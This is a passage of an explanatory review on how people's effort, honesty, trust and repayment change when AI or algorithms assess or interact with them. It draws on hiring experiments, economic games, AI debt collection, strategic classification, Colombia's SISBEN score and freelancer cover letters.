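People who wrote captions for ChatGPT to assess produced more text in less time. ChatGPT gave these captions lower grades, but the graduate students gave them slightly higher ones, so the finding that quality fell depends partly on comparing captions of the same length. The students gave about one extra point for every 100 characters, so 22 more characters should have raised their grades by about 0.22 points, but the grades were only 0.10 higher. ChatGPT gave half as many extra points for length, which implies a gain of 0.11, but its grades were 0.27 lower. With length held constant,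 quality was lower by 12% to 21% of a standard deviation, depending on the grader and the instructions given to ChatGPT. A company that only wanted good captions might not mind, since the students graded the longer ones at least as highly.

Pasting, which Almog and colleagues used as a sign of outside help, does not explain the lower quality. The graduate students gave pasted captions higher grades, which is why they graded the group writing for ChatGPT higher overall. When the researchers looked at pasted and unpasted captions separately, the two groups no longer differed in the students' grades or in writing time. ChatGPT still preferred captions written for a human, however, and captions written for ChatGPT were still longer.

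Beliefs about which judge is more lenient do not explain the result either, because each writer competed for bonuses only with others who had the same judge. The researchers suggest that people cared more about a human's approval. When asked how happy a high score made them, regardless of the money, people with a human judge averaged 4.41 out of 5 and people with ChatGPT averaged 4.09. Caring about approval would be closer to a trust-based response than to an attempt to satisfy a guessed rule, but the evidence for it is self-reported. The researchers also suspect that some writers kept their captions short because they thought a human would prefer concise ones. If so, those writers were wrong, since the graduate students rewarded length more than ChatGPT did.

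The extra pasting may have more to do with the human judge than with the machine. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers who chose between their own answers and an AI's recommendations relied on the AI 30.5% of the time when nobody was watching. They relied on it 14% less (about 4 percentage points) when a human resources specialist could see their reliance. People may use whatever tools they have unless they fear that another person will think less of them for using them. That fear has some basis, as Almog and colleagues cite a study in which people who evaluated applications for a charity penalised cover letters that seemed to have been written with ChatGPT.

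Tool use also varied widely between people. Of the 208 writers, 26 pasted text in at least 18 of the 20 rounds. The difference in pasting between the two groups is about what ten more people pasting in every round would produce. Suppose a company trained a model to pick good writers using captions judged by humans, then told new applicants that an AI would judge them. Some applicants would now rank at the top because they used ChatGPT. The model would choose wrongly if the company wanted people who could write unaided, but not if it only wanted to buy the best captions.

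### When an AI conducts the interview

In the largest experiment in this area, an AI conducted some of the interviews, but humans still assessed the applicants. For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with a recruitment company that fills entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. Between March and June 2025, they randomly assigned 67,056 applications to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Recruiters then reviewed the interview and a standardised test and decided whether to make an offer. At the start of the call, the AI told applicants that it was an AI and that a human would make the decision.

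| Out of every 10,000 applications | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 870 | 973 |
| Started the job | 563 | 662 |
| Still employed after a month | 462 | 542 |

The AI interviews led to 12% more offers, and the additional offers do not seem to have gone to unsuitable people, since 17% more applicants were still in the job a month later. Most recruiters at the company had expected the AI to do no better than they did. In a later version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add that workers hired after AI interviews were no less productive.

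AI-led interviews covered 6.8 topics on average, against 5.5 for those led by recruiters. Applicants exchanged more turns with the AI, asked fewer questions and gave fewer short signals of attention or agreement. In the recruiters' own interviews, these patterns were associated with a higher chance of an offer. Where recruiters had to record a score, they rated AI-led interviews slightly higher, at 2.01 against 1.90 on a three-point scale. But applicants interviewed by the AI did no better on the test afterwards, and their language scores were slightly lower.

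Jabarian thinks the AI brought out more useful information. In Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, he argues that if the AI had only made applicants with weak people skills look better, they would not have performed well with customers once hired. The retention figures fit this explanation, although a month is a short time to judge an employee. Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the recruitment company after the study.

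A model could still go wrong if its developers trained it on interviews led by humans and then applied it to interviews led by the AI. In the recruiters' interviews, each additional topic was associated with a 3.6-point higher chance of an offer, partly because recruiters cut an interview short when an applicant did not meet the requirements. The number of topics therefore partly reflected a decision they had already made. The AI cut interviews short much less often, so a model that used only the number of topics would raise the average applicant's predicted chance of an offer by about 4.5 points. A new cut-off would correct this if every applicant gained the same amount, but the number of topics would also have become a worse guide to which applicants were promising. A model that included test scores and background information would be less affected, because the link between topics and offers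 almost vanished once the researchers accounted for these.

The recruiters adjusted to the change. After a human-led interview, an applicant whose interview score was one standard deviation higher was 10 percentage points more likely to get an offer. After an AI-led interview, the difference was 7 points, and the recruiters relied more on the language test. A model with fixed weights would have relied on the interview score as much as before.

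A human assessed every applicant, so the experiment cannot show how applicants behave when they expect a machine to judge them. For a similar reason, *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of recruitment systems, records a system's power to interview separately from its power to hire. None of the work it reviewed established that a machine could safely make the final hiring decision.

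An AI interviewer can also change which applicants a model receives data on. In Jabarian and Henkel's experiment, 78% of applicants who chose an interviewer picked the AI, and they had lower test scores than those who picked a recruiter. About 5% of applicants assigned to the AI ended the interview because they did not want to talk to it. But in *Better Together* (2025), only about a quarter of applicants invited to an AI interview completed it. That interview took 30 to 40 minutes, which may have deterred applicants as much as the AI did.

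## Do people trust, cooperate and repay less when a machine decides?

A job applicant who exaggerates to an algorithm is trying to influence its decision. A borrower who already has her loan has less reason to impress anyone, but she can still choose how hard she tries to repay it. Economists study such choices with two simple games played for real money.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. In the trust game, an investor decides how much money to send to a trustee, and the experimenter multiplies that amount, usually by three. The trustee then decides how much, if any, to send back.

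A loan resembles the trust game, with the lender as investor and the borrower as trustee. People could trust a machine less, by sending it less money as investors, or repay it less, by returning less money as trustees. The lending example concerns repayment, but many experiments measure only trust.

### Playing against a declared bot

People may treat a bot differently from a person simply because it plays differently. To separate this from the effect of believing that a partner is a bot, Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, had 698 people in the United States and Canada play at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with either a person or a bot. They told about half of the participants the truth about which it was and told the rest the opposite. The bots ran a learning algorithm called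 S++, which rewards cooperation, forgives occasional lapses and punishes prolonged defection.

People cooperated 46% of the time with bots and 41% of the time with humans, averaged over those who knew the truth and those who did not. But a bot lost about ten percentage points of cooperation when its partner knew what it was. The paper plots the rates for the four groups as curves over the 50 rounds and does not state them as percentages. If human partners also lost ten points when people took them for bots, the averages and group sizes imply roughly these rates:

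| | Participant believed the partner was human | Participant believed the partner was a bot |
|---|---|---|
| Partner was human | 46% | 36% |
| Partner was a bot | 51% | 41% |

A bot that passed for a human did better than a real human, and a declared bot did worse.

People cooperated less with supposed bots throughout the 50 rounds and did not learn to cooperate with declared bots. Declared bots eventually matched the cooperation rate between humans, but only because humans had become less cooperative with each other. The researchers told another 190 people that players tend to do better if they treat the bot like a human, but this advice made essentially no difference.

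Believing that their partner was a bot had no clear effect on people's cooperation in the first round. In the second, they were less likely to cooperate with a supposed bot, whether or not it had just cooperated. The bots' algorithm, S++, keeps its strategy as long as it earns a target payoff, which starts at the level for mutual cooperation and falls when partners defect. The target fell further for declared bots, which made them less likely to try for mutual cooperation. An algorithm that learns while in use can therefore behave differently because of how people respond to its label.

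Labelling a player "AI" does not always change how people cooperate. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), bots labelled "human" or "AI" always cooperated, never cooperated, or played tit-for-tat, copying what others had done. Nearly half of participants expected cooperation and cooperated themselves under either label, and the share was slightly higher for "AI". Participants received only anonymous, aggregate feedback about their group, so they could not blame a machine for any particular move. This may be why they treated the two labels alike.

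### When ChatGPT decides for someone else

People who cheat a lender's algorithm take money from the lender. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 3,552 people in the United Kingdom in which a person's money was likewise at stake. Of these, 2,905 played five games in which ChatGPT could decide for one player, who still received the resulting money. In most versions, the other player made two choices, one in case the first player decided and one in case ChatGPT did.

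Besides the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma, they played three others. In the stag hunt, a player earns the most by cooperating if the other player also cooperates. In the coordination game, both players earn more if they name the same planet. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split 10 units of money, and both get nothing if the other refuses.

| | When the person decided | When ChatGPT decided |
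|---|---|---|
| Trust game: investors who sent money | 74% | 62% |
| Trust game: average return, out of 6 | 2.55 | 2.35 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperated | 56% | 49% |
| Stag hunt: cooperated | 76% | 70% |
| Coordination game: named the most common planet | 69% | 60% |
| Ultimatum game: average offer, out of 10 | 4.81 | 4.53 |

In an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (2024), the researchers estimated that the choices people made when interacting with ChatGPT would lead to payoffs about 6% lower than the choices they made with humans. The loss was not significantly smaller when people had used ChatGPT before, or when ChatGPT was instructed to imitate the preferences of the person it acted for.

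Some of this behaviour probably came from wrong expectations. Participants rated the AI as less trustworthy and cooperative than people, but ChatGPT always cooperated in both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. A player who defected against it in the stag hunt earned 5 units instead of 8. Defecting in the prisoner's dilemma earned 8 units instead of 5, but participants' low opinion of the AI suggests that few realised it would always cooperate.

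Trustees returned 8% less when ChatGPT, rather than a person, had decided to trust them, even though a person would receive the money either way. Wrong expectations cannot explain this, because trustees chose how much to return if the investor had already sent the money, so they had nothing left to predict. This is the closest parallel in these games to a borrower who repays a loan officer but not an algorithm. However, the same people answered for both cases, and seeing the two questions side by side may have encouraged different answers.

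The loss disappeared when people did not know whether ChatGPT had decided. In this version, players could secretly let ChatGPT decide for them, and did so 41% of the time. Their partners knew this was possible and expected it to be common, but behaved as they did towards a human. On an index of how much people's choices contributed to payoffs, these partners scored 0.71, compared with 0.69 for people who knew they faced a human. When delegation was visible, people scored 0.71 towards humans and 0.63 towards ChatGPT. The average of those two scores, with a 41% weight on ChatGPT, is about 0.68, which is what people in doubt would have scored if they had allowed for how often ChatGPT decided.

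Dvorak and colleagues' result suggests that borrowers who merely suspect an algorithm may behave like those who don't think one is involved. Suspicion would then do the lender little harm, at least in terms of trust. It may matter more when people are trying to impress, since the job applicants who most strongly suspected an algorithm also reported adjusting their behaviour slightly more.

People may be better able to tell a machine's decisions from a human's if they also see the reasons for them. Dvorak and colleagues asked the remaining 647 participants to tell ChatGPT's decisions from human ones. They did no better than chance in any game except the prisoner's dilemma. Once they could also read the reasons given for each decision, they did better than chance in every game except the coordination game.

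### Robots that people trusted as much as humans

In *Trust in Humans and Robots* (Schniter, Shields and Sznycer, 2018), investors sent about as much money to robots as to people. Each investor had $10 and could send any part of it. On average, they sent $6.01 when the recipient was another person, $6.11 when it was a robot, and $6.18 when it was a robot whose earnings went to another person. With 71 to 85 investors in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a 10% fall in the amount sent.

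The robots were simple computer programs that picked each return at random from those human trustees had made after receiving the same amount. The investors knew this, so they had no reason to expect a robot to return less than a person. Dvorak and colleagues' participants, however, had to guess how ChatGPT would behave. The two results are consistent if investors avoid machines mainly because they expect to get less back. A lender might then win some trust by publishing how its algorithm has treated people, although the general advice that Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues gave their participants had no such effect.

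The experiment did not test whether people repay a robot, because the robots were never investors, but the emotions participants reported give some reason to expect a difference. Investors felt guiltier the less they sent to a human. The same was true, though less strongly, when they sent money to a robot that earned it for a human. When the robot had no human beneficiary, guilt was unrelated to the amount sent. A borrower who pictures only a machine on the other side might likewise feel little guilt about defaulting. Reminding her of the people behind the machine may not be enough to make her repay, because Dvorak and colleagues' trustees knew that a person would bear the loss and still returned less.

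### When people learn their score

Participants in these games learned that a machine was involved, but not what it had predicted about them. Bauer and Gill, whose experiment moved people's behaviour towards wrong scores, were interested in what happens when an institution discloses the prediction. Their example is an employee who learns after starting a job that an algorithm had predicted he would perform poorly and that the manager who hired him knew this.

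They offer two explanations for why he might then work less hard. One is anchoring, the tendency to start from whatever figure is at hand and adjust too little. The low score becomes his starting point for judging what the job requires, even if nobody else has seen it. The other is moral wiggle room, the use of an ambiguous situation as an excuse. Since the manager hired him despite the score, he can tell himself that she never expected much.

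Bauer and Gill also compared scores from an algorithm with scores from a human expert. When the decision-maker had overridden the score, people moved towards the score only if it came from an algorithm. They seemed to interpret the override differently in the two cases, and this affected what they thought others expected of them.

Suppose a loan officer approves an applicant whom an algorithm has rated as likely to default, and the bank then tells the applicant her rating. On Bauer and Gill's account, this could make her more likely to default, and if she did, it would look as if the officer should have followed the algorithm's rating. Telling an applicant about a favourable rating might make her less likely to default. If so, the lender in the earlier example could lose repayments by revealing that an algorithm makes the decisions, but recover some of them by telling borrowers that the algorithm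 has rated them as reliable.

### Human and AI debt collectors

In *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied people with real debts to a Chinese online lender, which used human and AI callers to chase payments that fell overdue in 2021 and 2022. The AI talked with borrowers in a synthetic voice that they could easily recognise as non-human.

The lender ran a randomised experiment on borrowers who had fallen behind for the second time and still owed more than 300 yuan (about $42). The AI called half of them from the second to the fifth day after the due date, and humans took over on the sixth. Humans called the other half throughout.

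Choi and colleagues also compared debts just below and just above 300 yuan. Under a separate rule, the AI permanently kept nearly all debts of 300 yuan or less, while humans took over larger debts by the sixth day. Most of the larger debts also started with AI calls, so the early gap in this comparison understates the difference between AI and human callers.

| Time since the due date | Shortfall when the AI called for four days | Shortfall when the AI kept the debt |
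|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 9 points | 4 points |
| 30 days | 0.8 points | 9 points |
| 1 year | 0.7 points | about 5 points |

The shortfalls are percentages of the overdue amount, with later repayments discounted. In the randomised experiment, the shortfall peaked at 12 percentage points on the fifth day, when human callers had collected about 50% of the overdue amount and the AI about 38%. A model trained on the human callers' records would have overestimated early repayments to the AI by almost a third.

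The errors would have varied between borrowers, so a lender could not have corrected them by lowering every prediction by the same amount. When the AI kept handling the debt, the long-run shortfall was only about 2% for borrowers with high credit scores but larger for those with low scores. Choi and colleagues suggest that reliable borrowers mostly need a reminder, which an AI can give, whereas others need persuasion.

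Promises explained part of the difference. According to *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), communication is the most powerful way to sustain cooperation between people, largely because people make commitments and keep them. In the first call they answered, borrowers were 21 percentage points less likely to promise payment to the AI than to a human. They were also less likely to keep the promises they made to the AI. Borrowers who promised a human were 20 points more likely to pay by the end of the same day than those who promised the AI, even though the human callers accepted promises to pay by the end of the next day. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people also broke promises to a computer more easily than promises to a person.

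These results do not isolate the effect of knowing that the caller is a machine, because the AI was also a worse caller. It followed a script and sorted replies into seven types, and its first conversations averaged 28 seconds, compared with 47 for humans. Humans also called 29% more often on the first day of contact. Choi and colleagues estimate that the AI's longer waits between calls explain only about 1.7 points of the 8.8-point gap that day, but they cannot separate the effect of poor conversation from that of borrowers' attitudes to machines. Borrowers were about as likely to hang up on a human within ten seconds as on the AI, so they were not simply refusing to talk to it. A more capable AI caller might therefore collect more even if borrowers felt no greater obligation to it.

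Choi and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that comes closer to isolating the effect of telling people they are dealing with a machine. Luo and colleagues (2019) found that AI callers sold loan renewals as well as proficient human callers. When the AI disclosed at the start of the call that it was a machine, its success rate fell by 80%. However, those customers were deciding whether to accept an attractive offer and owed the caller nothing.

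The AI's calls had lasting effects. Borrowers it had called for only four days were 2.3 percentage points more likely to miss their next monthly payment and 1.3 points more likely to miss the twelfth, although humans had long since taken over. Weekend calls and calls from inexperienced staff also brought in less money at first, but that loss mostly disappeared within days. Those calls still worked much better than the AI's, so a human as ineffective as the AI might have done the same lasting damage. Unlike repayment in the lending example, the Chinese borrowers' repayment recovered mostly but not fully when people took over again.

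### Who makes the call and who makes the decision

Other lenders' experience also suggests that borrowers respond to people. *Personal Communication in an Automated World* (Laudenbach and Siegel, 2025) found that late borrowers who spoke to a bank agent were more likely to clear their arrears, and less likely to fall behind again, than those who did not. The likeability of the agent's voice also mattered. The alternative to speaking with an agent was an automatically generated payment request, according to Goethe University Frankfurt's *Direct interaction with bank employees speeds up loan repayments*. The benefit may therefore come from having any conversation, and a machine that can hold one might provide some of it.

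*A Personal Touch* reports an experiment with text-message reminders at two microlenders. The reminders reliably improved repayment only if they included the loan officer's name, and only among clients whom that officer had served before. First-time borrowers did not respond to the name. This supports the idea that some borrowers repay partly out of obligation to a particular person. It also suggests that replacing loan officers with an algorithm would weaken that obligation less among new customers, who have never met an officer.

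An algorithm can improve repayment when people make the calls. *Algorithmic Decisions in Debt Collection* reports a randomised experiment in the Netherlands in 2020 and 2021, in which either an algorithm or human officers chose which late borrowers to call. The algorithm's choices led to higher repayment with fewer calls. Human collectors still made the calls, according to Choi and colleagues, so borrowers had little reason to think about a machine. The algorithm also relied partly on notes that collectors had written. If the lender replaced the collectors with AI callers, borrowers might feel less obliged to repay, and the lender might lose the notes the algorithm used.

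People may also behave more openly with a machine. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues suggest that people may find it easier to criticise a product or someone's performance when talking to a bot, because nobody has to save face, though they did not test this. Choi and colleagues cite research showing that people find it less unpleasant to do wrong in front of a machine than in front of a person. This lack of embarrassment could make it easier both to break a promise and to admit to something shameful.

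More honest answers could still make a model's predictions less accurate. Suppose only the heaviest drinkers admit to a doctor that they drink, and a hospital trains a model on those interviews. The model learns that patients who admit to drinking are at high risk. If a computer then asks the questions and moderate drinkers admit to it too, the model will overestimate their risk.

### How far do the games carry over?

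In Dvorak and colleagues' study, trustees returned 8% less when ChatGPT had decided. If repayment in the lending example fell by the same proportion, it would drop from 90% to about 83%. The expected profit on a loan would shrink from 12.5 to 3.7, but the lender should still lend. The right decision would change only for groups near the cut-off, those that repay between 80% and about 87% of the time under a loan officer.

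Real borrowers may respond more or less strongly than this. A trustee who keeps the money in a game faces no penalty, whereas the Chinese lender charged late fees and reported defaults to credit agencies, whether a person or a machine had made the calls. These penalties give borrowers a reason to repay even if they feel no obligation to a machine. But a game that lasts a few minutes cannot show any resentment that builds up over a year of payments.

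More importantly, these experiments did not vary who approved a loan. Choi and colleagues compared callers who contacted borrowers already behind on their payments, and the trustees in Dvorak and colleagues' games responded to a stranger's gift of a few units. Borrowers may care much more about who demands repayment than about who approved the loan.

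## What happens when people adapt to the rule itself?

A borrower who feels the same about machines and loan officers may still change her behaviour once she knows what earns a loan. Her response then depends on the rule, whoever applies it. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) modelled such responses as a game in *Strategic Classification*, and most later work builds on their model.

### The game

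The game has two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury is the decision-maker, who publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. Contestant stands for the people the rule applies to. They see the rule and can change their features before Jury applies it, but each change has a cost. Write *x* for a person's original features, Δ(*x*) for the features after the change, *f* for the published rule, *h* for the correct decision and *c* for the cost. The payoffs are:

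Jury: the probability that *f*(Δ(*x*)) = *h*(*x*)

Contestant: the average of *f*(Δ(*x*)) − *c*(*x*, Δ(*x*))

Jury therefore applies its rule to the changed features, but wants the decision that was correct for the original ones. Contestant wants to be accepted at the lowest cost. Hardt and colleagues count acceptance as 1 and rejection as −1, so a person who would otherwise be rejected will change their features if that gets them accepted at a cost of less than 2.

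Jury moves first and cannot change its rule after seeing how people respond, a setup economists call a Stackelberg game. Jury's best rule is the performatively optimal one, because Jury accounts for how the rule will change people's features when choosing it.

### A pass mark of 600

In an invented example, a lender accepts applicants who score at least 600. A loan is worth 20 to an applicant, and raising a score costs 1 per point. There is one applicant at each whole-number score from 500 to 699, and only the 100 who start at 600 or more would repay. While nobody knows the rule, the lender decides all 200 cases correctly. Once the lender publishes the rule, the 20 applicants who start between 580 and 599 can reach 600 for 20 or less, so they get loans they will not repay.

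The applicant at exactly 580 would pay 20 for something worth 20. Hardt and colleagues assume that she stays put, while *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) assumes that she moves, as the example does.

The lender can correct its decisions by raising the mark to 620. The applicant at 599 would then have to pay 21 to pass, so gives up, while the applicant at 600 can just afford to pass. But applicants who start between 600 and 619, who used to pass without paying anything, must now pay between 1 and 20.

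| Pass mark | Lowest original score that passes | Correct decisions, out of 200 | Average cost of passing for a qualified applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 580 | 180 | 0 |
| 610 | 590 | 190 | 0.55 |
| 620 | 600 | 200 | 2.10 |
| 630 | 610 | 190 | 4.65 |

Milli and colleagues call the last column the social burden, which is the average cost that qualified people would have to bear to be accepted, whether or not they choose to do so. They prove that the social burden must rise if an institution makes its decisions more accurate than they would be under the original mark. The proof assumes that looking like a better prospect always costs more and that looking like a worse one costs nothing.

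At every mark in the table, applicants spend a total of 210 on raising their scores. When the mark is 600, all of this is spent by unqualified applicants, who would not have repaid. Raising the mark to 620 shifts the whole expense to qualified applicants, who would have repaid anyway.

The lender could also compromise on a mark between 600 and 620. Milli and colleagues give the example of an aid organisation after a natural disaster, where strict criteria would burden people in desperate need but lenient ones would let others use up scarce supplies. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) describes a way to include such social effects in training, so that a developer can choose how much accuracy to give up to improve them.

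A lender that only retrains its model would stop raising the mark at 610. When the mark is 600, the applicants from 580 to 600 all end up with a score of 600, and only one of these 21 repays. If the lender weighs both kinds of error equally, retraining raises the mark to 601, and applicants adjust their scores to the new mark. Each round adds one reliable borrower to the group at the mark and removes one unreliable borrower. At 610, the group has 11 reliable borrowers and 10 unreliable ones, so retraining no longer changes the mark, although 10 decisions are still wrong. Every mark from 610 to 620 is stable in this way, but only 620 is optimal.

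Milli and colleagues prove a general version of this for continuous scores and costs. The stable marks form a range, and the highest is the most accurate. The lower marks impose less social burden, which the researchers see as a reason to consider them.

### When some people pay more than others

A higher mark can restore the original decisions only if everyone needs the same effort to gain a point. Suppose a point takes 0.5 units of effort for half the applicants and 2 for the other half. If the mark is 620, the first half can gain 40 points and need a starting score of only 580 to pass, while the second half can gain only 10 and need 610. The lender then accepts some people who will not repay and rejects some who would. Raising the mark reduces the first error but increases the second, and lowering it does the reverse.

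Such differences are common. Milli and colleagues point out that wealthy people can buy followers on social media, while others have to attract them, and that students from poor families often know less about how to apply to selective colleges. They prove that raising the score needed for acceptance widens the difference in burden between two groups if every change takes proportionally more effort or money for one group. Under a further condition on the effort or money required, the difference also widens if qualified people in one group start with lower scores. Starting scores differed in this way in a sample of 301,536 US credit scores, where Black borrowers who repaid had lower scores than white borrowers who repaid. The researchers had to assume how much effort or money it takes to raise a score, so the data do not establish how large the extra burden would be.

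Most models use many features, so a decision-maker has to know what each one costs to change. Researchers have tried to measure these costs in a field experiment in Kenya. Hardt and colleagues found an efficient way to learn a nearly optimal rule if costs are separable, meaning that the cost of a change is a value for where a person ends up minus a value for where she started, as with the price of extra books. For general costs, they proved that even approximating the best rule is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* shows that, under a standard assumption, no fast method can always find even a locally optimal rule.

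A decision-maker who can only roughly estimate what people lose by gaming a rule may still do better by taking that loss into account. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. They estimated what spammers would lose by changing their messages, such as by removing a link to malicious software, and simulated how the spammers would respond. In these simulations, their method outperformed a standard classifier even when the estimate was wrong and there was little gaming.

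### Gaming and improvement

In Hardt and colleagues' model, applicants can't become better borrowers by changing their features, because the correct decision depends only on their original features. Suppose instead that applicants raise their scores by paying off debts, which makes them reliable borrowers. At a mark of 600, everyone who starts at 580 or more now passes and repays, so 600 is still the right mark. Raising it to 620 would lose the lender 20 good customers, because applicants between 580 and 599 could no longer afford to reach the mark and would leave their debts unpaid.

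Gamers and improvers look the same on the day they apply, since in either case 21 people score exactly 600. The lender can tell which group it has only by waiting to see who repays. Some rules encourage improvement more than others, but a lender that raises the cutoff as soon as it sees applicants clustered there may punish the improvement it wanted.

People can game a rule without cheating. Hardt and colleagues use the word "gaming" for methods that break no rules but give people an advantage the decision-maker did not intend. A rule can also still work after it is published. In *The incompatible incentives of private sector AI*, Slee (2019) considers an employer that interviews only people with degrees. If able people find it easier to get a degree, only they will bother, and the employer can go on using degrees to identify them. If getting a degree takes everyone the same effort, weaker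 applicants will get one too, and the employer can no longer tell them from able ones, although every degree is genuine.

The economist Michael Spence analysed such cases in 1973. He argued that a feature works as a signal when it costs more to acquire for people who lack the underlying quality. In the pass-mark example, everyone paid the same price of 1 a point. If unqualified applicants had paid 21 a point, none of them could have reached 600, and the lender could have published its rule safely.

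### People can game human judges too

People can adapt to a human's rule in the same way. If a loan officer always approved applicants who brought a letter from their employer, people would find out and bring letters. As long as she kept to her rule, the game would be the same, with her as Jury. A model trained on her files would then be learning from applicants who were already gaming her rule.

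But an algorithm gives people more reason to look for a trick, because a trick that works on a bank's algorithm works at every branch, while one that works on a loan officer may fail on her colleague, who has different habits. Slee notes that this scale also creates a market for intermediaries, such as search-engine optimisers, who make it easier for clients to adapt. People can also pool what they know. Milli and colleagues mention self-published romance authors who used private chat groups to exchange advice on gaming Amazon's book recommendations. Authors have also tried to influence AI reviewers.

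An algorithm is also easier to probe than a loan officer, who would probably become suspicious by the third attempt. Someone who could apply repeatedly, with a different score each time, could find a whole-number pass mark between 501 and 700 in at most eight attempts by halving the remaining range with each one. Hardt and colleagues doubt that secrecy is a reliable defence, partly because outsiders can often work out a rule from its decisions.

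A small trial may not reveal any of this. Slee argues that people have little incentive to game a system while its decisions hardly affect them. They start to invest in gaming it once it operates at scale, and by then the institution may depend on it.

### Colombia's poverty score

In the 1990s, Colombia began using a poverty score called SISBEN to decide who could get social benefits. Municipal officials organised interviews about each family's housing, utilities, education and circumstances. A computer program turned the answers into a score from 0 for the poorest to 100 for the least poor. Urban families with a score of 47 or less qualified for subsidised health insurance.

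The central government gave municipal officials the formula sometime after July 1997. In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, Camacho and Conover (2010) examined records from 1994 to 2003 for about 18 million people in towns and cities. They found no clear jump at the threshold in the early years. From 1998, many more people scored just below it than just above it, and the gap grew until 2003.

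Changes in the economy do not explain the jump. Camacho and Conover calculated the same score from household surveys conducted in 1993, 1997 and 2003, in which nobody had anything to gain from their answers, and found no break at 47. The timing also separates the effect of knowing the rule from the effect of the rule itself, because the formula had been in use for years before officials received it.

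The records contained other signs of manipulation. About 415,000 people belonged to families whose answers were suspiciously similar to those of other families in the same municipality and month. Of these people, 97% scored below 47, compared with about half in the 1993 survey. 91% had their interviews after 1997. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day and gave them all a score of 31.

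People other than those being assessed also gamed the system. There were stories of families who hid their possessions or borrowed children for the interview, but Camacho and Conover focus on local politicians, who could win votes by making more people eligible. They found that the jump at the threshold was larger where mayoral elections were closer. A one-standard-deviation increase in competition was associated with a jump about 0.18 standard deviations larger. The final scores mostly matched the recorded answers, so whoever manipulated the scores had usually done so by changing the answers.

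The pass-mark model explains the jump at 47, because people who pay for each point have no reason to go further than they must. It does not explain the 45,000 scores of 31, which an official could produce as easily as a 47 by inventing a whole set of answers. If officials did this, lowering the threshold to 40 would have excluded honest families with scores from 41 to 47 without stopping the false entries. A model of poverty later trained on these records would partly learn what officials had written on the forms.

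### Cover letters after ChatGPT

A good rule can also fail when adapting to it costs less, even if people learn nothing new about it. Suppose the cost of raising a score in the lending example falls from 1 to 0.1 a point. All 200 applicants can now reach 600. To restore its original decisions, the lender would need a mark of 800, and the average cost of passing for a qualified applicant would rise from 2.10 to 15.05. If scores cannot exceed 700, no mark will separate the two groups.

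Large language models made cover letters easier to write. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied 2.7 million applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers submit a price and a short written proposal. They used a language model to grade proposals from 0 to 18, mostly on how closely each one addressed the particular job.

Before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, a proposal one standard deviation better improved a worker's chance of getting the job as much as lowering the price by $26, a substantial amount for jobs priced between $30 and $250. From late March 2024, the same improvement was worth only about $15. This comparison understates the decline because grades had also become more spread out, so one standard deviation covered more points. Galdin and Silbert's estimates imply that each extra point was worth about $9 before and about $3 afterwards.

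Proposals had been informative because good ones took effort. Workers who spent longer on an application generally wrote a better-tailored proposal, and those who made more effort were more likely to complete the job successfully. In April 2023, the platform introduced an AI tool for writing proposals. Among proposals written with the tool, those that took less time had higher grades. A good grade also no longer predicted that the worker would do the job well.

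Galdin and Silbert then simulated a market in which proposals revealed nothing about ability. Compared with the market before ChatGPT, employers hired workers in the top fifth by ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Able workers tended to need higher pay, so they lost out once they could compete only on price. Average wages fell by 5%, which roughly made up for the weaker hires for employers. On the real platform, unlike in the simulation, employers still gave proposals some weight.

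Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, looked more closely at the introduction of the platform's writing tool, using 5.8 million applications from 2023 for jobs in internet marketing and PHP programming. Using the tool raised their measure of tailoring by 1.31 standard deviations, and access to it helped workers most if they had previously written generic letters. After the tool's launch, the link between a well-tailored letter and a reply from the employer weakened by 52%. GPT-4 had come out a month earlier, so the tool may not have caused all of this.

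Employers could not see who had used the tool, and workers who wrote their own letters lost out too. The link weakened by 70% for letters written with the tool and by 36% for those written without it. The link between a worker's reputation on the platform and getting a reply grew 22% stronger. Reputation is harder to fake, but workers new to the platform have not built one yet.

The employers in both studies were people, and they adjusted quickly. Cui and colleagues observed the change within a month of the launch. The decline was 51% among employers who had recently hired on the platform and about 29% among the rest. A model trained on hiring decisions from 2022 would have kept rewarding tailored letters as before until someone retrained it. However, Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, wages or completed jobs, so losing one signal may do limited harm when employers have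 others. Both studies used data from the same platform, where most jobs are short and employers can see reviews of past work. An employer hiring graduates for permanent posts may have fewer other signals to rely on.

When AI makes writing easier, selection can even become more accurate for some groups. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright, 2026) reports experiments in which employers and start-up investors judged material from people with or without access to ChatGPT. Access made their judgements 4% to 9% less accurate overall, but more accurate when the material came from people in non-English-speaking countries. An example from Milli and colleagues may help explain this. Grammatical errors in a job application can be a sign of carelessness in a native speaker, but a qualified applicant who learned English later may make them too. If ChatGPT removes those errors,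 an employer loses a clue about the native speaker but is no longer misled about the other applicant.

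## Can a model look accurate after deployment and still decide wrongly?

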